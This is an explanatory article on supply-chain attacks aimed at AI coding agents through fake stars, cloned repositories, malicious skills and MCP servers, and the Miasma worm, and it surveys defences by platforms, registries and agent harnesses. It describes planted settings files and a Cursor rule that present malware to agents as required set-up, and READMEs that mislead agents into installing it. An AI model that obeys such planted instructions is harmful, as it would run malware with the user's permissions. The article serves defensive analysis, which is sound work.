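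An agent can also look up which published packages depend on a program. An established project rarely adds a dependency by accident, so a few established dependents are better evidence than thousands of stars. But an attacker can publish 20 packages that all depend on the malicious one, so the number of dependents alone is unreliable. The agent has to check who owns them, ideally starting from projects it already trusts, as the flow-based scores do. This signal is also of little use for skills and MCP servers, because people run them directly and other software seldom builds on them.

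### Vendor links and verified names

An agent looking for a company's MCP server should start from the company's own documentation, because anyone can write a README that links to the company's website, but only someone who controls the website can link back. Some projects also list their official accounts in a file named SECURITY.md. A copied repository includes that file too, so the agent should read it only at an address it has another reason to trust.

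Many honest tools have no vendor link. Ines Moravec, for example, wrote the imaginary Tallywell server without the company's help, and the company may never have heard of it. If a tool has no vendor link, the agent should tell its user that the tool is unofficial.

Names in the official MCP Registry carry some of the same information. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a publisher who logs in through GitHub gets a name beginning with "io.github" and the account's username. A publisher can instead use a web domain written backwards, so the company's own server might have a name beginning with "com.tallywell". The publisher must prove control of the domain through its DNS records or a file on the website, according to the registry's documentation on pkg.go.dev.

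Such a name is good evidence if the agent already knows Tallywell's domain. An attacker who registers a similar domain gets an equally valid name for it. Labels that catalogues add are harder to interpret. MCP Playground's *Databricks MCP Server* page marks the honest server as "Official", although it comes from a developer's personal GitHub account, not Databricks. The label probably means only that the server is in the official registry.

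An address can also pass to a new owner. When a GitHub user changes their username, GitHub redirects links from the old name to the new one. Someone else can then register the old name, create a repository at the old address and receive its visitors. GitHub retires the address of a repository that has had enough downloads, but someone can still take over the address of a less popular one.

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, looked for skills exposed in this way. They registered the abandoned usernames and entered the repository names to check whether GitHub would allow them, without creating the repositories. Seven repositories were open to takeover, and two marketplaces, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, sent users to them for 121 skills. Those on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, but one skill had 2,032. The researchers kept the usernames so that nobody else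 could take them.

Seven is a minimum, because the researchers had to register each account by hand and tested only repositories with at least five stars. ClawHub avoids the problem by storing the skills itself. On the other sites, an agent could compare the repository's creation date with the date of the listing, since a repository created after its listing may have a new owner.

### Signatures and build attestations

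Sigstore is a free service for signing software without a permanent key. A developer or an automated build on GitHub presents a login token, and Sigstore returns a certificate that names the account or build and expires within minutes. The developer or build then signs the file, and a public log records the signature.

Build attestations can use the same machinery. An agent that wants to check one has to:

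1. calculate the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and compare it with the hash in the attestation
2. check that the signature is valid
3. read which repository and build process the attestation names
4. compare them with the ones it expected

An attacker can pass the first three steps without forging anything. If the owner of the fake Tallywell repository builds the malware on GitHub and signs it through Sigstore, the signature is valid and the attestation correctly names the lookalike account. Only the fourth step can expose the fake, and only if the agent learned which account to expect from a source other than the fake's README. That source could be the vendor's documentation, a version the user installed earlier, or a trusted project that already uses the software.

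The check is strong when the identity is known. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades build records. At its Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record. SLSA (2026) says this protects against impostor packages, because an attacker can't produce a record that names a repository they don't control. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from influencing one another or accessing the signing identity. npm's built-in attestations reach Level 2.

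An agent can't refuse all software without attestations, because it would have to refuse most honest projects too. A change from earlier versions is a stronger warning sign than a lack of attestations alone. If the last ten versions of a package came with attestations from one repository and the newest has none, the agent has good reason to wait.

### Security scores and component lists

OpenSSF Scorecard is a free tool that runs automatic checks on a repository and scores each one from 0 to 10. It checks, for example, whether a second person reviews changes and whether the owner protects the main branch from direct edits. Another check looks for automated workflows that run strangers' code with the project's own permissions, which attackers commonly exploit.

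A high score suggests that the project is harder for outsiders to compromise. It doesn't show that the owner is honest, because the owner of a malicious repository can turn on the same protections. Ines loses points because she works alone and nobody reviews her changes, while an attacker with two accounts can use one to approve changes made by the other. Scorecard is therefore more useful for comparing established projects than for recognising a fake.

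A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, so users can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. The publisher writes the list or generates it with a tool, so a malicious publisher can leave out the malware.

### Older copies and the download itself

An agent can look for an older version of a project by searching GitHub and the web for an unusual sentence from its README or code. This is easier if the commit history was copied too, because searching for a commit's identifier can lead to the original. Git calculates each identifier from the commit's contents and everything before it, so copied commits keep their identifiers.

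The older project is often the safer choice, though the newer one may be a legitimate fork or a continuation of abandoned work. The newer project's changes should show whether it is legitimate. In the clones Orchid found, the last change added a link to an archive. This check can't catch fake projects that weren't copied from another project, such as the README-only repositories Trend Micro described.

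Island advises companies to reject any skill or MCP server that installs through a downloaded executable. It says legitimate ones consist of source code and a manifest, a file that describes the program. The rule is slightly too strict, since some legitimate servers come as compiled programs, but it is still a good reason to list what a download contains before running any of it.

The agent should judge the files together. Trend Micro found that in an archive from the 2025 campaign, the program for running Lua code and its supporting library were harmless in themselves, so a scanner that judged each file separately could clear both. The warning sign is the combination of a launcher, a Lua runtime and a text file full of disguised code, which Sansec also found throughout the fake repositories it examined.

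A careful attacker can make this check harder. The archive in the fake Oura repository held an extra file containing a disguised script. An agent might notice the file only by comparing the archive with the original project. The skill from Air Security's experiment contained nothing harmful, because the harmful instructions appeared later on an outside website.

### Two FakeGit projects, check by check

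The table applies the checks to two repositories that Island identified. "No help" means an honest project could easily produce the same result.

| Check | What the agent fetches | Copy of awesome-claude-skills | Fake Databricks server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | GitHub's record of the repository | No help: 63 stars and 18 forks | No help: apparently one star at most |
| Age | Creation dates | No help by July 2026 | Helps only beside the original, which is 14 days older |
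| Dependents | Package registries | No help | No help |
| Vendor link | The vendor's documentation | No help: community collections need no vendor | Leads to Databricks' own servers instead |
| Registry name | The registry entry | Shows that the account isn't the named author's | Shows that the account isn't Databricks' |
| Signature or attestation | Release files and registry records | No help | No help: the original has no attestation either |
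| Scorecard | The project's score | No help | No help |
| Older content | A search for a distinctive phrase | Caught | Caught |
| Download | The README's links and the archive's file list | Caught | Caught |

The first fake has the same name as ComposioHQ's famous collection, but its contents seem to come from a different repository. Its README, reproduced on agskills.dev's *mckinsey-consultant* page, credits the skills to "Fleury", a former McKinsey analyst. Fleury's own awesome-claude-skills, a much smaller collection described in agent-skills.cc's *Awesome Claude Skills* (2026), contains the same three skills, for management consulting, viral articles and tracking US government shutdowns. An agent could have found an older project to compare with the fake by searching for its name, which leads to ComposioHQ, or its contents, which lead to Fleury.

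Catalogue dates could have misled an agent about whether the fake or Fleury's collection came first. On agent-skills.cc, the fake was dated 15 January 2026 and Fleury's collection 6 February. The site probably last updated the entries on those dates, since Fleury's consulting skill last changed on 7 November 2025, according to Vibe Index's *mckinsey-consultant* page. The fake's agent-skills.cc entry also labelled it "Recommended" when it had two stars and one fork.

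An agent could have found enough warnings in the README without searching elsewhere. Its instructions included running a Windows installer, although skills are folders of text and scripts. The link for contacting Fleury led to the malicious archive. The named author also didn't own the account, but that alone would be weak evidence. Shan reports that among 117 honest research projects, citation details published in different places disagreed in 83.9% of the cases that could be compared.

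By May 2026, skills.sh had recorded 591 installs from the fake repository. Many of them may have done no harm. The site's command installs a skill's folder, and the attackers had put the malware archive in the folder of the shutdown tracker, a skill that accounted for 72 of the installs. Even then, someone had to unpack the archive and start the launcher for the malware to run.

For the second fake, an agent searching for an MCP server with 263 Databricks tools in 28 areas would have found PyPI's *Databricks MCP Server* page. The page describes a package with the same numbers, names its author and gives a one-line installation command. PyPI (2026) lists the package's first release as 9 February, two weeks before the fake repository appeared.

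The fake's README listed Python as a requirement, but its link for downloading Python led to the same ZIP archive as every other link. The archive contained no Python code and no server. GitHub displays a link's text more prominently than its destination, but an agent that reads the README's source sees both.

Signatures would not have helped an agent tell the two Databricks projects apart. According to PyPI, the original's author uploaded the package without using PyPI's trusted publishing system, so there is no proof of which repository it came from. An agent that required such proof would have rejected both projects. The vendor check would have led to neither project, because Databricks' *MCPs* page directs users to servers that Databricks provides, which would have been the best choice for many users.

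An agent could catch both fakes with a few requests. It would read the README's source, search once for a distinctive phrase, check the creation dates of the results, and list the files in the archive. It should download the archive in an isolated environment and not run any of the files.

### Scanner warnings in context

Marketplaces already scan skills for malware, but their scanners disagree widely. Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. The marketplaces' own scanners had flagged 46.8% of the skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Five scanners had examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Together they flagged 8,402 of these, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

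The researchers checked whether skills that two scanners had rated as high risks still looked suspicious when compared with the surrounding project. They randomly sampled 3,000 pairs, each a skill and a repository containing it, and could download 2,887. A language model compared each skill with the repository's README and some of its code, and judged whether they matched and whether the repository looked malicious. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious.

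The 46.8% figure comes from ClawHub, whose skills the researchers left out of the second step because they had no GitHub repository to examine. The difference between 46.8% and 0.52% therefore doesn't measure the effect of examining the repository. Koi and Antiy also found hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub. The result shows that most of the scanners' serious warnings about skills on GitHub are probably false alarms.

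The number of missed attacks is less certain. Two researchers inspected 20 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged all 18 that were still online to be harmless. With a sample that small, as many as 15% of the flagged repositories could still be malicious. The 113 pairs the researchers couldn't download might also include repositories GitHub had removed for malware.

Holzbauer and colleagues also gave each pair a context score, based 70% on how well the skill matched the code and 30% on the repository's age, activity, size and popularity. Attackers can buy popularity and wait for a repository to age, and FakeGit's operators kept their repositories active by replacing the same commit every few hours.

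Judging by the study's own numbers, the 30% seems to add little. The suspicious repositories scored almost the same as the whole sample on age and popularity (41.1 against 42.9), but lower on the match with the code (51.5 against 65.2). Repositories with flagged skills also looked no different from a random set of 1,500 in age, size or popularity.

A full clone could do well even when the code is checked, because its skill, README and source files all come from one legitimate project and therefore match. The model read at most 100 lines from each of three files, so it could easily have missed an archive elsewhere in the repository. The researchers acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could hide malware this way. Their method costs about one cent per skill, so an agent could run it before every installation and add the search for an older copy.

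### When an honest project is compromised

In June 2026 a worm called Miasma (malware that spreads by itself) infected projects with real reputations. It steals the access tokens on a developer's computer and uses them to infect every repository the developer can change. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) lists 123 infected repositories. One was Microsoft's Azure/durabletask, which had 1,718 stars. The attacker got in with a token stolen from a real Microsoft contributor. Another maintainer lost control of five repositories in 49 seconds.

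These projects would have passed nearly every reputation check. Their stars, owners and ages were real, and a link from Microsoft's documentation would have led to the right repository. The malicious commits were unsigned, but most legitimate commits are unsigned too.

The worm also used coding agents to start its program. It added settings files to one maintainer's repositories so that Claude Code and Gemini CLI would run the program at the start of a session. For Cursor, it added a rule that described the program to the agent as a required part of the set-up. According to SafeDep, copying such a repository was safe, but opening the copy in one of these tools could run the program before the agent had inspected anything.

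The commit history showed few signs of the attack. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* follow-up examined 808 malicious commits and found that all but three carried the name and email address of a real maintainer. The attacker had also backdated the commits to between 2013 and 2026, so that each fitted its branch (a separate line of development within a repository). On 11 June, six days after SafeDep published its list, 86 of the 123 repositories were still infected. The maintainers of MeterSphere's helm-chart had cleaned the main branch but missed three others.

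Inspecting the files did reveal the infected branches. Each contained a program of more than four megabytes at the same unusual path, and SafeDep searched for it without unpacking the repositories or running anything. An agent could run the same search, but its harness would have to do so before opening the folder.

Miasma also defeated build attestations. On 1 June, as SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* (2026) describes, it published 96 malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages on npm, all with valid attestations. The signatures were genuine, although Microsoft (2026) calls these records forged. The attacker had gained permission to add branches to Red Hat's repositories and ran a rewritten build process from there. npm checked the names of the repository and build file, which were correct, but did not check the branch.

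But the attestations did record the branch each version came from. The last clean version of one package came from "main", the project's usual branch, and the next came from a temporary branch with a random name. An agent that checked only whether the signature was valid would have installed the malware, but comparing each new attestation with the previous one would have revealed the change.

Even that comparison would have missed an attack three weeks earlier. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious files under the name of TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript libraries. They planted code in a store of temporary files that TanStack's real release process later used, then stole that process's login token while it was running. The malicious files' attestations named the right repository, build process and branch.

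The security company StepSecurity told Infosecurity Magazine that the packages carried valid Level 3 attestations. SLSA disputes this, because the build service did not keep builds separate, as Level 3 requires. That separation would have kept the planted files out of the release. An independent rebuild from the same source could also have exposed the malware, since a clean build should have produced different files.

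The attackers did leave one trace, since GitHub recorded that both build runs that published the malicious packages had failed. Standard verification tools don't check a run's outcome, but an agent could look up the run that produced a package and refuse the package if the run had failed.

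## What can platforms, registries and agent makers change?

GitHub can see the internet addresses from which accounts connect, which no agent or outside researcher can look up. It could often tell when one party controls many accounts, such as the 200 that starred the fake Tallywell server, even if their public activity looked unrelated. A registry has less information about the accounts, but it decides what to list and how to describe it. The harness is the last program that can stop an installation.

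### What GitHub could do with suspect stars

GitHub could leave suspect stars in place but stop counting them, a practice known as shadowbanning. A mistake would do little harm, because a wrongly suspected user would lose only the star's effect on the count. Sellers of fake stars would not be notified that GitHub had recognised an account, but they could find out by starring a test repository and watching its count. GitHub would also have to show the lower count in the interface from which catalogues copy their figures.

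If a platform silently discounts fake stars, a malicious project may look merely obscure. A public note about the discounted stars would warn visitors, but it would also let anyone smear a rival by buying stars for the rival's project.

GitHub could also weight each star by the account that gave it. Suppose a star from an account with years of varied activity counts as 1, and one from a week-old account as 0.05. The fake Tallywell's 200 stars would then be worth 10, while Ines Moravec's 90 would be worth at least 45 even if only half came from established accounts. Sellers would switch to older accounts, which cost more, and stars from honest newcomers would count for little.

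StarScout's developers also suggest using fake stars to direct searches for malware. Even in the peak month of July 2024, StarScout found campaigns in only about 113 repositories a day, few enough for GitHub to scan every download they offered. When GitHub finds malware, it could also check what else the accounts that starred it have starred. Both searches would have missed the Walmart server with five stars, unless those stars came from accounts that GitHub already suspected.

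### What GitHub has done

GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* already forbid fake accounts, automated starring, impersonation and taking part in markets for fake activity. GitHub's *Disrupting the Experience of Other Users* adds that starring many repositories in a short time can lead to restrictions, even without proof that anyone paid. The policies give GitHub full discretion over enforcement and set no deadline for acting on a report. Users can appeal if GitHub disables their account or content.

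GitHub has acted on large reports. According to Techzine, it removed the repositories and accounts that StarScout's developers reported in July 2024. That year it also disabled accounts in the Stargazers Ghost Network. IBM's *3,000 "ghost accounts" on GitHub spreading malware* reproduces a statement in which GitHub cited its ban on content that "directly supports unlawful active attack or malware campaigns". GitHub's rule against automated starring would have let it act before anyone found malware.

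GitHub's response time to Orchid's findings varied widely. After Orchid reported the first two clones, GitHub didn't reply for two weeks and took about six weeks to remove them. When Orchid published the list of 10,000 repositories in June 2026, GitHub deleted all of them within hours. Orchid ran the same script again a few hours after publication and added the new results to the article, but those repositories stayed online for a month, according to Orchid Files' *What does GitHub’s security team even do?*

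Orchid then showed that anyone could find more of them by using GitHub's search box to look for READMEs that linked to ZIP archives with version numbers in their names. The same search returned 111 repositories on one attempt and 4,400 on another, so an outsider can't use it to count them. GitHub could run a complete search of its own data.

Orchid concludes that GitHub knew about the scheme and chose not to do more. GitHub may have had reasons it didn't give. Orchid's first, simpler searches also returned many legitimate repositories, so automatic deletion would need a careful check of each archive, but that doesn't explain why repositories Orchid had already listed stayed up. GitHub responded faster to the first wave of the game-cheat network in November 2026.

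The blog ai.rud.is (2026) criticises GitHub for removing most of the repositories with fake star campaigns but leaving many of the accounts that took part. Those accounts can promote other repositories. But StarScout's evidence against any one account is weak, and some of the remaining accounts may belong to real people. GitHub could use its private records to distinguish real users from fake accounts.

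### What the official MCP registry checks

The official MCP Registry, still in preview at the end of November 2026, now lets only an organisation's owners publish under the organisation's GitHub name, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. Previously, any member could publish a server in the organisation's name or overwrite an existing one. Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026), a copy of the official rules, also lists a check that the publisher owns the package behind an entry. That check makes it harder to claim somebody else's package, but an attacker can still pass it with a malicious package they uploaded themselves.

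The MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but they keep servers that are buggy, have security flaws or duplicate others. A clone therefore stays listed until somebody shows that it is malicious or that its owner has submitted it repeatedly under different names.

When the maintainers remove a server, they usually mark it as deleted but leave its description available to other catalogues, which can keep advertising the server if they ignore the mark. These catalogues may also add figures that the official registry left out, and the MCP Registry's *Terms of Service* give a repository's star count as an example. Agents are expected to use these catalogues instead of the official registry's own list, so an agent may see the verified name beside an unverified measure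 of popularity.

### ClawHub after its boom

ClawHub has far more activity data and scanning than the official MCP registry. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested how useful the data and scanning were. Between 20 March and 22 June 2026, the number of skills listed on ClawHub nearly doubled, from 33,399 to 65,175. About 78% had no stars or comments to show that anyone had looked at them closely, although 85% of the readable ones contained text suggesting that they used sensitive abilities, such as running commands or connecting to the internet. The test for such text was broad, since a web address could count as evidence of internet access.

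Xiong and Zhang then checked which skills were still listed on 14 July. They tested seven simple features, including downloads, stars, number of versions and number of files, but none consistently predicted whether a skill would remain. Across all the skills listed in June, those with more downloads were more likely to remain, but among skills created before 20 March, the more popular ones were more likely to disappear.

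Disappearance is only an indirect measure of safety, because a skill might disappear when ClawHub removes malware or when an honest author withdraws it, and 97.5% of skills stayed anyway. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, looking for malicious intent in 6,309 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp. On skillsmp, which shows stars, it found signs of a threat in 5.8% of the least popular group, 7.4% of the middle group and 6.6% of the most popular. On ClawHub, which shows downloads, the rate fell from 4.6% in the least popular group to 2.0% in the most popular.

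So downloads may be a weak sign of whether a ClawHub skill is safe, but a skill with many downloads can still be malicious. The sample left out the most popular skills, and the researchers judged the rest with a scanner that their own company, Metano Labs, sells or uses in its work. About a third of the suspected threats were openly labelled as hacking tools and may not have been meant to deceive anyone.

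ClawHub's three scanners were a poor substitute for human review. Of the 61,990 skills that all three covered, they disagreed about 23,702. Blocking every skill that at least one scanner flagged would have removed 39% of the 61,990, while blocking only those that all three flagged would have removed 0.7%.

To find out which scanner was right, two reviewers judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. Xiong and Zhang weighted the reviewers' judgments to represent a pool of 276 skills.

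| Scanner | Skills of concern that it flagged | Flags that the reviewers agreed with | Acceptable skills that it cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% | 81% |
| Static analysis, which reads files without running them | 22% | 75% | 95% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% | 85% |

The reviewers had concerns about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. A concern could involve privacy or money as well as malice, so these figures don't mean that the best scanner misses 39% of malware. The pool may also underrepresent attackers who update their skills often to evade scanners, because it includes only skills whose current files exactly matched an archive from March.

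A registry could show which scanner examined which version and what it found, instead of giving each skill a single safety badge. It could also keep skill files and comments available so outsiders can check its work. ClawHub's public archive of skill files became inaccessible during Xiong and Zhang's study, and the site stopped supplying the text of comments, where an earlier victim might have left a warning.

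### Delays and copied READMEs

A registry could hold each new listing for a day or two before agents can install it. Defenders spotted the malicious PyPI packages linked to the skills.sh attack within two hours, so a short delay could prevent much of the harm from attacks caught quickly. The delay helps only if someone examines the software during that time.

The delay would have to apply to updates as well as new listings, because attackers on skills.sh published harmless skills and changed them later. Delaying updates would also hold back urgent security fixes, so a registry would need a fast route for them. A delay at the registry cannot catch instructions that a skill loads from an outside website, as the skill in Air Security's experiment did.

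Registries should also reconsider whether to reprint READMEs. Glama's page for the fake Gmail server, for example, included the attacker's download link. A registry could instead describe each tool in fixed fields, leave out download links and send visitors to the repository for instructions. The repository would still contain the malicious README, but if GitHub removed it, no copy would remain on the registry. A registry that keeps a copy could show the copy's date and delete it when the original disappears.

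### Catalogues and trial runs for employers

A company can avoid much of the public market by letting agents install only from its own catalogue. JFrog's *Security and Validation* describes one such product, which lets a company choose the MCP servers each project may use and the tools agents may call within them. The servers still run with the user's permissions, so a malicious server that gets into the catalogue can reach whatever the user can.

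A catalogue should approve particular versions rather than everything from a famous publisher, because even a famous publisher can be hacked. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that in June 2026 Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its own repositories after hackers planted malware aimed at people using AI coding tools. Glama's *MCP Registry Security Analysis* proposes personal lists of allowed and blocked servers, but also suggests checking download counts, which a simple script can inflate.

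Employers can try new software in an isolated environment before approving it. Pandey and colleagues did this with nearly all of their 6,309 skills, recording the programs each one started and its attempts to connect to the internet. The trial runs flagged 44 skills as threats and reading the files flagged 303, with only 11 flagged by both. Some of the trial-run flags matched patterns already known to cause false alarms.

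A trial run shows only what a skill does on that run. Half of the skills appeared able to run shell commands, but only about one in twelve did so. Some contained a set-up script that the agent never started, because no other file mentioned it. Malware can also delay its harmful actions or look for signs of a test environment. A trial that turns up nothing suspicious is therefore weak evidence of safety, though an unexpected attempt to read passwords is a good reason to stop.

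### Rules in the harness

A rule in the harness runs every time, whatever the model has concluded, while an instruction works only if the model remembers it, recognises when it applies and resists a plausible exception in a README. The rule doesn't need the specific warnings that helped the models in Bagmar and Saraf's tests, but its designer has to anticipate the danger.

For a project like the fake Tallywell server, the harness could do the following before it allows an installation:

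1. identify the exact repository, account and version that the command would fetch
2. compare them with the user's approved list and with any version installed before
3. list the files in an unfamiliar download without opening or running them
4. stop if the download contains an unexpected program, and show the user the facts directly

The last step matters because an agent misled by the README may repeat the false description when it asks for approval. The harness can instead show that the account is nine days old and that the supposed Python library contains a Windows program.

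To protect against malware, the harness would have to control downloads and new programs at the operating-system level, or confine the agent to an environment without credentials. A list of approved websites wouldn't be enough, because FakeGit kept its malware on GitHub, which almost every developer needs to reach. Checking only familiar installation commands would miss a short script that the agent writes to download and run a file.

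Agent makers should also be careful with the permissions that a skill's author requests. The skill format has a field for tools that the agent may use without asking, but it doesn't prevent the skill from using others. Pandey and colleagues found that 770 skills had such a list, and 304 of those lists included abilities that the skill didn't appear to need. A harness could ignore these requests until the user confirms them.

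These checks slow the agent down. Looking up an account might add a second, but testing a program in isolation could add minutes to a task the user expected to finish in one minute. False alarms also distract users. If a rule wrongly stops one installation in 100, and one in 1,000 is malicious, users will see about ten false alarms for every real attack and may start approving every installation the rule stops.

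### Does US law forbid fake stars?

Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has prohibited selling or buying fake indicators of social media influence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misuse of fake indicators of social media influence* (2024), a buyer breaks the rule if they knew or should have known that the indicators were fake, and the indicators materially misrepresented the buyer's influence for a commercial purpose. A seller can be liable if customers could use the indicators that way.

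The FTC's rule doesn't mention GitHub, but it could apply to a start-up that buys stars to impress investors. The law firm BCLP's *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Fake Indicators of Social Media* says the rule covers any metric the public uses to assess someone's social media influence, including likes, saves and followers. A GitHub star resembles both a like and a save, and the FTC counts indicators from bots and hijacked accounts as fake.

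A defendant could reply that GitHub is a tool for developing software, or that stars measure interest in a project rather than its owner's influence. A hobbyist might have no commercial purpose. The case looks stronger against a merchant who openly sells stars to businesses than against many of the buyers, but a court would first have to decide whether the law covers stars.

Nobody had faced charges specifically over fake GitHub stars by April 2026, according to the blog ai.rud.is, which lists a maximum penalty of $53,088 per violation. According to the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), the agency can obtain civil penalties only if it shows actual knowledge of the violation, or circumstances from which a court can fairly infer that knowledge. Developers and users can't sue under the rule themselves.

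The FTC has pursued similar sellers before. The company Devumi and its owner agreed to settle the first such complaint five years before the rule existed (Smith and Gordon, 2019, *Website and Its Operator Settle FTC Charges They Sold Fake Indicators*). The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) also reminds businesses of the ban on fake indicators. Enforcement might drive some merchants out of business, but it would do less against malware operators, who already commit more serious crimes and can create their own accounts.

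### The case against strict gates

Strict requirements also keep out honest newcomers. Ines Moravec would fail a rule that required a vendor link, a second reviewer or many dependents, while a large company would pass even after hackers had broken into one of its repositories. If agents recommended only established tools, new ones would struggle to gain the users they need to become established.

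Detectors can also flag innocent projects, as StarScout's developers warn, and someone could buy stars for a competitor's project to get it banned. Platforms should therefore discount suspect stars readily but require much stronger evidence before deleting a project, and they should give its owner a way to appeal.

Agent makers can draw a similar distinction by limiting what new software can reach. An unfamiliar server could run in isolation with sample data, and get access to real accounts only after someone has checked its files and source. Ines would still have to wait for that check, but people could try her server in the meantime.
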